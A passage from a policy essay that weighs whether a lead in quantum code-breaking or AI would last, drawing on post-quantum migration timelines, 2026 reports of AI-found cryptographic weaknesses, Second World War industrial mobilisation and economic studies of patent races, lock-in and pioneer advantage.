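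Falling estimates of the number of qubits needed to break a code can shorten a lead as well as bring the first code-breaking machine closer. Suppose the leader has 120,000 usable qubits and the follower has 60,000. If a newly published method cuts the requirement from a million to 100,000, only the leader can break the code. If it cuts the requirement to 50,000, both can break it immediately, and the leader has no time advantage despite having twice as many qubits.

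This levelling effect depends on publication, which is becoming less complete. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, released a new estimate of the quantum computing resources needed to break elliptic-curve encryption, but withheld the circuits and instead published a mathematical proof that they exist. They also expect "late-joiners" to attempt a rapid breakout as the requirements fall, possibly with stolen designs.

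The first machine would also be slow, although the staff paper warns that its owner could put at risk "essentially all encrypted data". At Gidney's estimate of about five days per key, one machine would break roughly 73 RSA keys a year. Elliptic-curve keys are easier to break. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break one in 18 minutes, or 80 a day. But many internet connections create a new key for every session, so an archive of stolen traffic could involve millions of keys, and the owner would have to choose which to break. Some would justify days of work, such as a key that signs software updates for millions of computers.

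A follower with a faster design could overtake the first builder of a code-breaking quantum computer. The atomic design needs about 10 days to break an elliptic-curve key. If the leader used it, a follower that built the superconducting machine a year later could break these keys 800 times as fast.

### How long the advantage would last

The value of the first code-breaking quantum computer depends on how much the old encryption still protects when the machine arrives. The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

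Mosca's inequality, named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, is a test of whether the defence will come in time. X is how many years a secret must last, Y is how many years the move to post-quantum cryptography will take, and Z is how many years remain before a code-breaking machine exists. If X + Y is greater than Z, some secrets will come out too early.

Suppose secrets must last 10 years, migration takes 5 years and the machine arrives in 8 years. The exposure is 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 years. A message sent just before the migration ends, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15, but anyone who has a copy and the machine can read it from year 8. A message sent today is readable for the last two of its ten years.

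In this example, defenders finish three years before the machine exists and still lose secrets. When it arrives, the machine can open seven years' worth of traffic that is still sensitive, everything sent from two years ago until the migration ended. After that the archive goes stale:

| Years from now | Sensitive traffic the machine can still open |
|---|---|
| 8 | 7 years' worth |
| 10 | 5 years' worth |
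| 12 | 3 years' worth |
| 15 | none |

If a follower's machine arrives a year after the leader's, the leader has one year in which only it can read stored traffic. Even a permanent monopoly on the machine would not give a permanent advantage in code-breaking, because the machine would decrypt nothing of value after year 15. The leader might still do lasting harm with what it learned before then, and some information, such as weapon designs, must stay secret for much longer than ten years.

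The Commission's case is stronger if migration is slow. Kop and Federici write that replacing encryption has historically taken a decade or more, and that weapons, industrial controls and satellites take longest. With a 10-year migration, the exposure in the example rises to 12 years. The quantum computer would also arrive two years before the migration finished, so its owner could read some live traffic and forge signatures. Forgery works only on systems that still accept the old signatures, so a five-year migration would have prevented it.

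### The deadlines for changing encryption

In June 2026, the US government shortened its own migration to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires federal agencies to move their most important systems by 31 December 2030 for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, and by 31 December 2031 for digital signatures. It makes sense to move key establishment first because an attacker can store encrypted messages to decrypt later but gains nothing from storing signatures.

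The earlier government-wide target was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). If a code-breaking machine appears at the end of 2035, the new deadline cuts the exposure of secrets that must be kept for a decade, from ten years to five.

Many systems fall outside the deadlines. National security systems follow a separate timetable. For contractors, the order only requires regulators to propose a rule with a 2030 deadline. Banks, utilities and hospitals have no deadline, and Kop and Federici complain that the government is merely asking these institutions politely.

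A Chinese machine would be worth less as the United States migrates to quantum-resistant encryption. The value of an American machine likewise depends on how fast China migrates, which it can do using the published standards or its own. The first machine therefore gives its owner power mainly over whoever migrates late. A country that put everything into being first and neglected its own migration would be open to the same attack once a rival built a machine.

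A few targets cannot migrate to quantum-resistant cryptography. Babbush and colleagues count about 1.7 million bitcoin stored in an old format that leaves the public key visible to everyone, and many of the owners have lost their private keys or abandoned their coins. Whoever had the first machine could take these coins, worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and leave none for the owner of the second. That sum is far too small to give anyone control of the world, and the thefts would be visible on a public ledger.

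### Whether the leader would stay ahead

An essay from the Hoover Institution, adapted from its 2026 report *The Quantum Revolution*, rejects the idea of a single quantum race. It separates computing from sensing, which makes very precise measurements, and communication, which can reveal eavesdropping. The United States leads in computing and China in communication, while the United States, Europe and China compete closely in sensing. No country makes all the parts. Finland makes some of the best refrigerators for cooling processors, the Netherlands and Switzerland make detectors, and Japan supplies many of the lasers. The essay predicts that a breakthrough at Stanford or Cambridge would be "global knowledge within months".

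That prediction is plausible for university research, but less so for a secret Chinese programme or for the circuits that Google is withholding. A follower who knows how a quantum computer works must also still build one. Unlike the thief of an AI model, someone who steals the plans still needs refrigerators, lasers and years of practice. Scattered suppliers make it hard for one country to monopolise the field, but they also give a coalition ways to hold a follower back. The essay itself compares some of these suppliers to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make advanced chips.

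The main difference from AI is that AI systems can help with the research that produces better AI systems, while a quantum computer's ability to factor large numbers does not help engineers reduce errors, cool a chip or trap more atoms. A quantum computer might help indirectly by simulating materials. The staff paper lists superconductors among the possible applications, and a better superconductor could lead to better qubits. But engineers would have to find the material, learn to manufacture it and build a new machine, so any gain would probably come slowly.

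Another reason to expect a durable advantage, according to the staff paper, is that developing quantum technology involves solving new and varied problems rather than refining something that already works. This could equally favour the follower. Part of the difficulty now is that nobody knows which type of machine will succeed, and the first success would show everyone, unless the owner hid it. The paper also reports that the different types use largely separate hardware and software, and that expertise may not carry over between them. Years of work on superconducting circuits might therefore be of limited use if atoms turned out to be the better choice.

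The Commission's staff argue that countries that combine quantum technology with AI-driven research will "compound their advantages exponentially". There is good evidence that AI helps quantum computing. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes how a search guided by a language model found circuits that break RSA with fewer resources, and Babbush and colleagues report that AI has sped up the search for better error-correcting codes.

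For the advantages to compound, quantum computers would also have to improve AI, or at least the research that AI does. They might help by simulating chemistry accurately, but the staff paper gives no measurement or model to support the word "exponentially". The Hoover essay finds only two clear uses for quantum computers, code-breaking and the simulation of quantum systems. If nearly all the help goes from AI to quantum computing, then the AI lead is the one that grows, and quantum computing is one of many fields that benefit from AI.

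Espionage may be a more realistic way for one advantage to lead to another. The owner of a code-breaking machine could read its rivals' research on AI, weapons and quantum computing. The owner would gain most in the fields where it was behind, so the machine could be more useful to a country that trailed in AI than to one that led.

### What AI found in 2026

In 2026, AI began to find weaknesses in cryptography without a quantum computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

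On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. The most prominent is a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Other results strengthen the case for a different family of lattice systems. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

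CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, but expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It therefore advises organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace one scheme quickly. This matters for the Commission's claim because migration ends the first machine's advantage only if the new encryption stays secure. If someone broke it, defenders would have to start another migration, and Y in Mosca's inequality would reset to the full length of that migration.

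Separate discoveries concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (The Rupture Brief, 2026) and urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration (Shao, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, 2026). But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company had separately discovered weaknesses in encryption used on the internet, during tests of models it had not yet released. These are mathematical weaknesses, and they leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact. The companies named no algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

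Both companies brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If everyone did the same, Y in the earlier example would fall from 5 years to about half a year, and the exposure from 7 years to two and a half. The owner of a quantum computer that arrived in year 8 could then read far less. So a warning about one way of breaking encryption also reduces the reward for being first with another.

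The two discoveries suggest that a lead in finding such weaknesses may be short. Two laboratories with similar models reached the same kind of result "in recent months", apparently independently. A mathematical discovery is also harder to keep exclusive than a quantum computer, because a rival can repeat the work with a good enough model or steal a short document containing the result. The companies pointed out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

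But this is only one case, and the public evidence is thin. The Rupture Brief reports that the companies will not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart. The statement also doesn't establish that the companies found the same weaknesses. Both are American companies near the frontier, so we can infer little from their timing about how far behind a Chinese laboratory would be. The public heard about these discoveries because both companies reported them to the US government, which chose to issue a warning. A government that wanted to exploit such a weakness would have kept quiet, so near-simultaneous discoveries are more likely to become public than long secret leads.

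## The case from 1939–1940: mobilise industry before the contest is decided

A third argument for hurry is that a country has to start building years before it needs the results. Its supporters compare the present with 1939 and 1940, when Germany had spent years arming and the United States had hardly begun. Factories, machine tools and trained workers take years to assemble, so the weapons a country has in a given year depend on what it ordered two or three years earlier. A government that waits until the danger is obvious can't make up the lost time. Supporters believe AI and quantum technology have reached the same point, where nobody has won yet but the side that starts building a year earlier will win.

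Kokotajlo used Germany in 1939 to ask what a 30-year lead would be worth. The mobilisation argument doesn't require such a long lead, and it could hold even if AI never speeds up AI research.

### The calls to mobilise

Benson Pham, a 2026 politics graduate, applies the comparison to AI in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. Pham argues that the United States faced a production crisis in 1940, and that compute and energy now have the role steel and rubber had then. He proposes a National AGI Consortium to speed up energy permits and grid connections and to fund research that no single firm would. Companies would hold most board seats and match the federal money, and Congress would have to renew the body every five years. Pham expects the country that builds this infrastructure first to set the terms of the following century.

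The excerpt from Eyck Freymann's book *The Arsenal of Democracy* that the speakers' agency WWSG published is mainly about ships, aircraft and munitions. Freymann wants a crash effort to rebuild American industry, so that China would expect to lose a long war over Taiwan. He also warns that if China captured Taiwan's chip factories intact, it might starve the United States and its allies of compute for AI.

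Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, compares the present to 1957 rather than 1939–1940. His *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny* reprints the physicist Edward Teller's warning from that year, with China in place of the Soviet Union. Teller feared that a rival could pull so far ahead in science that it would conquer without fighting. Sankar wants the United States to mobilise again, against an opponent with a third of the world's manufacturing. But his example also shows that a follower can catch up. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and by Sankar's account the United States had a full set of nuclear forces within five years.

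In making this comparison, the US government has mostly cited the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November and that was published in the Federal Register, describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy must combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories into one platform where AI agents can test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Quantum information science and semiconductors are among the six priority fields.

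The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) called the mission a "historic mobilization of resources" and named the Apollo programme as its inspiration. The order provides no new money, and its programmes depend on what Congress appropriates. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported contributions from several agencies. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported that in October the Department of Energy announced another $159 million in awards and an effort to develop error-correcting quantum computers. The mission had 297 projects at the end of its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

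Five billion dollars pays for a large research programme but very little industrial capacity. At Schmidt's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would buy a tenth of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. Zhang also reports a dispute about whether the money comes out of other research. Darío Gil, the mission's head, denies that it does.

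*The AI Fault Line* (2025) makes a stronger call, for a "wartime-level innovation surge" and a national mobilisation to bring both AI and quantum computing into the armed forces. It predicts that whichever country leads in combining the two will win future conflicts and define the rules of global order. It was published by the National Defense University's Eisenhower School, whose predecessor trained officers for industrial mobilisation before the Second World War. The paper has less authority than a presidential order, and its prediction depends on quantum computers greatly improving AI, which they have not done so far.

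In *America's Quantum Manufacturing Moment*, Narang and Levine (2025) describe quantum technology as a "winner-take-all competition" that will settle global power for a century. They want the United States to control factories and supply chains as well as own the companies. They cite Apple as a warning because it kept its designers and profits in California but came to depend on Chinese manufacturing. The article discloses that Narang works for a fund that invests in quantum companies. The Hudson Institute's *Winning the race in quantum computing* gives industry a smaller role. It attributes supremacy in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to having the biggest industrial base, and supremacy in the twenty-first to quantum computing.

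### How long it took to arm

In *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988), the economic historian Mark Harrison uses wartime estimates to compare each country's yearly output of combat munitions. His figures below are in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices.

| Year | Germany | Soviet Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 (average) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
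| 1940 | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1941 | 6 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 1942 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9 | 20 |
| 1943 | 13.5 | 14 | 11 | 38 |
| 1944 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 42 |

Before the war Germany produced as much as all its future opponents combined. In 1938 it spent a sixth of its national income on the military, while Britain spent 7%. Until March of that year, the British government kept to the principle that rearmament should not disturb normal trade.

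Germany concentrated on weapons for immediate campaigns, so its head start was much more in finished weapons than in the capacity to keep making them. Its opponents could not choose when or where they would fight, so they put more of their effort into factories and equipment for a long war. Soviet planners also spread defence orders through civilian industry, which gave them plants ready for conversion. German output did not grow in 1941, and by the time it accelerated in 1943, the gap with its opponents was too wide to close.

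American aircraft production shows how slowly industrial capacity grows. The United States built roughly 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and 6,000 in 1940. In 1944 it built more than 96,000, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the army air forces. Total weight rose faster than the number of aircraft, increasing 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, because the later aircraft were much bigger.

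British and French orders started the expansion. Factory floor space for airframes, engines and propellers grew from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. The official historians think these orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year (*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*).

In May 1940 Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft a year from an industry that could build 15,000 at most. That summer Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and the manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. The contracts to build four big bomber plants followed in February and March 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had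 produced an aircraft. None reached full production before 1943, so the country relied on enlarged older plants in the first year of the war.

William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to work for the government, did much to start the expansion. According to Chief Executive, he added military orders on top of civilian ones so that plants could retool and hire gradually. When Henry Ford refused to build Rolls-Royce engines, some of them for the British, Knudsen took the work to Packard. That autumn he proposed new bomber plants and brought more car companies into engine production. Private investors would not take the risk on this scale, so the government paid 89% of the $3.8 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

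Pham calls the wartime partnership of government and business "ruthlessly efficient". Alan Gropman, a historian of the mobilisation whose work Pham cites, disagrees. In *Industrial Mobilization*, he rejects the idea of an American production miracle. The United States had plentiful raw materials, skilled workers and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers. Those advantages allowed it to get through a slow and muddled start. Washington took from August 1939 to May 1943 to set up the agency that finally supervised the effort, and four earlier agencies had failed before Pearl Harbor.

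### What the head start was worth

The official estimate of a year applies only to aircraft, but a rough calculation can extend it to all American munitions. If all production had run a year late, output would have been $4.5 billion instead of $20 billion in 1942, $20 billion instead of $38 billion in 1943, and $38 billion instead of $42 billion in 1944. The loss is much smaller in the third year because production was levelling off. Even with the delay, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States would together have produced almost three times as much as Germany in 1942. The delay could have lengthened the war and caused many more deaths, but these figures alone do not show that Germany would have won. They do not account for whether Britain and the Soviet Union could have held on with less American equipment.

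Germany's victories in 1939 and 1940 are better evidence that a short lead can decide a contest. Its Blitzkrieg strategy was to win before an opponent could mobilise its resources, and this worked against Poland and France. Defeat took France out of the Allied coalition before any factories it had planned for 1942 could help it, and made its resources available to Germany.

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two periods. In the first, which lasted until about the end of 1941, surprise, speed and fighting skill counted for more than economic size, and at times the Axis powers seemed close to complete success. Harrison attributes their failure to win then largely to military mistakes, so a side with a smaller economy might have won if it had been quick enough. But production explains only part of Germany's early victories. The combined Anglo-French forces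 slightly outnumbered Germany's before the war, and the Germans beat them through better strategy.

In the second period, the larger economies prevailed. The Allied great powers had 2.4 times the output of the Axis great powers before the war, 2 times in 1941 and 3.3 times in 1944. Over the whole war, the Allies built 370,000 combat aircraft and the Axis built 144,000, according to Harrison's *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict*.

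Conquest gave Germany and Japan a chance to make their early lead permanent. By 1942 they held so much territory that, on prewar figures, the Allied advantage in output had fallen to 1.3 to 1. But Harrison finds that American output almost doubled between 1938 and 1944, while incomes fell wherever the Axis powers conquered. The captured economies were therefore worth much less to Germany and Japan than the prewar figures suggested.

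This makes 1940 an awkward precedent for the claim that the first to build will dominate. The country that started first lost, and the United States, which started years later, was on the winning side. Pham himself writes that America's adversaries had the first-mover advantage. The history does support the narrower warning that a follower needs enough time and safety to mobilise its larger economy, both of which the United States had and France lacked.

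It is also unclear which country now resembles the America of 1940, an industrial giant that could overtake an early leader. It is China if manufacturing in general is what counts, but the United States if compute is, according to Rhodium Group's projections.

### Plants, machine tools and steel today

| Aircraft in 1940 | AI | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and engine plants | Data centres | Plants that make and assemble quantum processors |
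| Machine tools | Chip-making equipment | Chip-making equipment, precision lasers |
| Steel and aluminium | Chips and electricity | Cryogenic refrigerators, detectors, special materials |
| Each aircraft takes thousands of hours to build | A trained model costs little to copy | One machine may be enough to break important codes |

The comparison works best for electric power. Pham cites waits of up to seven years to connect a data centre to the grid in some places, which is longer than the time from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft to the end of the war. A government that decided in 2030 that it needed more data centres in such a place might have to wait until 2037, unless it built separate power plants for them.

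Money is less of an obstacle than it was in 1940. Aircraft companies feared that peace would leave them with useless factories, but data centres already have civilian customers, so private companies are building capacity that the armed forces could also use. This is close to Knudsen's method, although nobody in his role is organising the work.

An early buyer may also be stuck with old equipment. By March 1940 Britain and France had realised that obsolescent American aircraft were little use against the Luftwaffe, and they asked for newer models. Similarly, a country that filled its data centres with chips in 2026 could see a rival buy much better ones for the same money in 2028, although the buildings and power lines would keep most of their value.

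The parallel does not hold for software, because a developer can train an AI model once and then copy it to any suitable computer. In January 1944 each B-17 bomber still took 18,600 hours of labour at Boeing's Seattle plant, so a country that wanted twice as many bombers needed far more workers and machines.

Improvements also spread faster in AI than they did in aircraft, because a developer can install a better model in the data centres it already has. The air forces could not stop their assembly lines for every design change, so they flew finished aircraft to special centres for alteration. At the peak, these centres employed more than 45,000 people.

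Running models takes chips and electricity, and a country with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model. A country that builds up its industry early therefore gains a fairly secure advantage in how much AI it can use. Its advantage in model quality is less secure, because a follower can copy or steal a model without building as much industry.

Quantum computing is less mature than aviation was in 1940. Narang and Levine report that IBM has deployed about 80 quantum systems since 2016, and that IonQ's factory near Seattle covers 105,000 square feet. The American aircraft industry had 90 times that factory's floor space at the start of 1939. Roosevelt's officials could order thousands of bombers of a type that already flew. Governments cannot order code-breaking quantum computers in the same way, because nobody has built one and the best design is still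 unknown.

The Department of Energy wants a quantum computer by 2028 that corrects its own errors and performs useful scientific calculations. Writers in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, predict that an American machine will do this by then. Such a machine could be valuable to chemists but still too small to break codes. A country with even one code-breaking machine could start on the most important keys, so the capacity for mass production that won the air war would matter less.

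The Hoover Institution report on quantum technology warns that applying the AI sprint model too rigidly is a "category error" that could misdirect money. The report still calls for early action because the supply chains are taking shape now. For quantum computing, the most useful lesson from 1940 may be to secure suppliers that several designs need, and to delay large orders for finished machines until one design works.

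### When fission research went secret

An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) draws a scientific comparison from the same period. It likens AI to the discovery that Albert Einstein described to Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939, and praises the president for acting swiftly. Roosevelt did set up a committee, but the Manhattan Project did not begin until 1942. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, argue that the bomb came from decades of practising open science, funding research with public money and welcoming foreign talent. They think China is now applying those lessons better than the United States.

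The bomb is also a poor model for industrial mobilisation. It cost around $2 billion, less than a twentieth of what the United States spent on aircraft, and it was ready only after Germany had surrendered. The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its rhetoric. The Manhattan Project pursued one goal in secret, whereas the Genesis Mission has hundreds of projects and is meant to share data among laboratories, universities and companies.

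Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, draws a narrower lesson about secrecy. In February 1939 Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained nuclear fission in the journal *Nature*. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, but told only the military. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, published in December 2025, Aaronson wrote that researchers who estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break real encryption would eventually stop publishing too, and might already have stopped.

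His prediction partly came true within months, when Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits behind their estimate. A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that anyone able to build such a machine could work out the estimates without help. This objection seems too confident, since Gidney's twentyfold reduction came from better methods alone. A follower who had to rediscover those methods could lose years.

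But secrecy is more harmful in cryptography than it was for the bomb. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb, which turned out not to be close, and saw no effective defence except the threat to reply in kind. Publishing their estimate would have helped bomb-makers and hardly anyone else. Encryption can be defended with post-quantum cryptography, and falling public estimates give banks, hospitals and governments a reason to adopt it. If researchers stop publishing estimates, the defenders lose their warning while the leader's machine gets closer. Aaronson advises migrating urgently, without waiting for clearer public evidence.

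Ceasing to publish research can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

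## The case that technological leads usually erode

Flyorov's letter to Stalin illustrates a pattern that sceptics of short leads regard as normal, in which followers learn where to look from a leader's success, or even its silence. All three arguments for hurry assume that a follower cannot catch up in time, and sceptics reply that followers usually have. They draw on economists' studies of races between firms and political scientists' studies of how technologies spread. Both sides can use the economists' work, because the economists also identify the conditions under which a tiny lead is enough.

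### When a small lead makes a rival give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, model two firms racing for a patent, one of which starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, but luck also plays a part, so the late starter could still win. However, if the patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not both firms', the late starter gives up immediately, however small the other's lead.

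Research loses money at first and starts to pay once experience has raised the chance of success. If both firms carry on, the leader will be the first with enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival. The follower, with less experience, would still expect a loss at that point and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start to avoid wasting money.

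A short lead may not be enough if the follower can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when research comes in stages, because a follower who gets lucky with a preliminary invention can move ahead and may force the old leader out. It can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can speed up its research before the leader reacts.

Suppose a patent is worth 100. In each period, a firm can take one research step for 10 or two for 30, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has done more research in total wins. If their totals are equal, each has an even chance of winning.

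If the leader always took the cheap single step, the follower could sprint and tie, which is worth 50 and costs 30. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up and the leader would waste the extra 20. So both have to be unpredictable. In the model's solution, the leader sprints 40% of the time and the follower gives up 60% of the time, which leaves the follower a 12% chance of winning the patent. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up.

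In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of a patent race, the leader wins because its rival gives up, which a rival government probably wouldn't do. They find that a larger prize keeps followers in the race for longer, and that if research is profitable for both firms whatever the other does, neither can deter the other. A government that expects the loser to be dominated has even more reason to continue. Secrecy, such as China's in quantum research, also helps the follower because the leader can't tell how far behind its rival is or when to speed up.

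A patent legally bars rivals from using an invention, but nothing comparable stops a second country from building the same AI model or quantum computer.

### When early luck decides

A small lead can also last because customers keep choosing whatever is already popular. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how this can let chance decide which technology prevails.

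Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. A customer gets a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier customer who chose the same one. Customers will then choose the technology they like less once it is at least three customers ahead.

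| Customer | Natural preference | Choice | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | A | A | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | B | A | 5 | 1 |

The sixth customer prefers B but chooses A, because they would get 13 from A and only 12 from B. Every later customer also chooses A. If the third, fourth and fifth customers had preferred B, B would have won in the same way by the sixth.

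*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, treats the competition as a random walk because technology A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one customer at each step until one side locks in. A starts with an even chance of winning. A lead of one customer raises that chance to two in three, and a lead of two raises it to five in six. Lock-in takes nine customers on average.

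The technology that gets locked in may not be the better one. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) suggests that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol cars if engineers had developed them as thoroughly. Petrol gained a small lead in America between 1896 and 1898 and never lost it. After lock-in, a small subsidy for the losing technology has no effect.

Arthur's result depends on strong assumptions. Customers must choose once and keep what they chose, and the benefit of popularity must keep growing. If that benefit levels off, Arthur notes, the two technologies can share the market. He also assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody owns them, so the winner is a technology, not a company or a country. Petrol cars beat steam cars, for example, but French, German and American firms all made petrol cars.

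The first assumption fits AI customers poorly. Harvard D3 describes a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, which found that most used several AI models at once. A company that already pays for two or three models can move work between them, whereas Arthur's customers must wait for their equipment to wear out before switching.

### How often pioneers stay ahead

Marketing research long seemed to show that the first firm in a market usually keeps a large share of it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that researchers got this result by asking surviving firms about their own history. Failed pioneers were missing from the data, and successful latecomers remembered themselves as pioneers. In the main survey earlier researchers used, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers.

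Golder and Tellis used books and periodicals, where possible ones written while each market was forming, to identify the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed and only 11% still led their markets. Their average market share, counting failures as zero, was 10%, compared with about 30% in earlier studies. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years.

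The firms that did well over the long term were often those that led when the market began to grow quickly. On average, those leaders had entered 13 years after the pioneer, and more than half of them were still ahead. For example, Pampers arrived in 1961, 11 years after the first disposable nappy, Chux, went on sale.

These figures depend on definitions. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as failed if sales under its original brand name ended, which would include a firm that renamed its product. They classed Xerox as a follower because 3M sold a copying machine first. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered a different market, plain-paper copiers. If markets are defined more narrowly, more of today's leaders count as pioneers. The same problem arises with AI, where either Google or OpenAI could count as the pioneer. Google published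 the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to build a mass market on it.

A pioneer's advantage also seems to depend on how new the market is. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, compared pioneers with early followers in industrial goods. Pioneers survived longer when the product was an incremental improvement, but not when it was really new. AI and quantum computing are much closer to really new products.

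Lieberman and Montgomery think a first mover keeps its advantage only if it has at least one of four things: technology it can keep to itself, scarce resources it can take before others do, customers who would find it costly to switch, or a product that becomes more valuable as more people use it. Followers save money by learning from the pioneer's mistakes. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years.

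Mansfield's figures show that leads erode, but not very fast. For two in five innovations, the lead lasted more than four years, and a four-year lead in AI would be enormous. Some firms also stay ahead for a long time. Lieberman and Montgomery report that Samsung led several generations of memory chips by spending the high early profits from each generation on the next. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* considers whether a country could do something similar with AI.

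Markets are in one respect a poor guide to contests between states, because a company like Ampex, which sold the first video recorders, can't use force against its competitors. The data show that being first rarely keeps rivals away by itself, but they don't cover cases where the leader is willing to use force.

### Why AI may keep several winners

So far the AI market looks more like the one sceptics describe than a winner-take-all contest. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, a study of app-store data for seven AI assistants, found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market, with little sign that they took users from the other leading assistants. But ChatGPT still had by far the largest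 share.

Others see more concentration. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the models other companies depend on. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, consider compute the main bottleneck, although they also report a dramatic rise in the use of open models. These findings are compatible with the OECD's, because a developer counts among the OECD's eight if its model is the best at a low price, even if that model is far from the best overall.

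*Multi-Ecosystem Competition in Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Diffusion*, a working paper RAND published in April 2026, explains why several suppliers might last. It adapts the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread, in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers have. In RAND's version, users can switch between competing AI systems based on "relative net value", which is a system's worth to them minus its cost, compared with the alternatives. According to a summary written by ChatGPT, which Pascal published as *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*, the paper's main conclusion is lasting segmentation.

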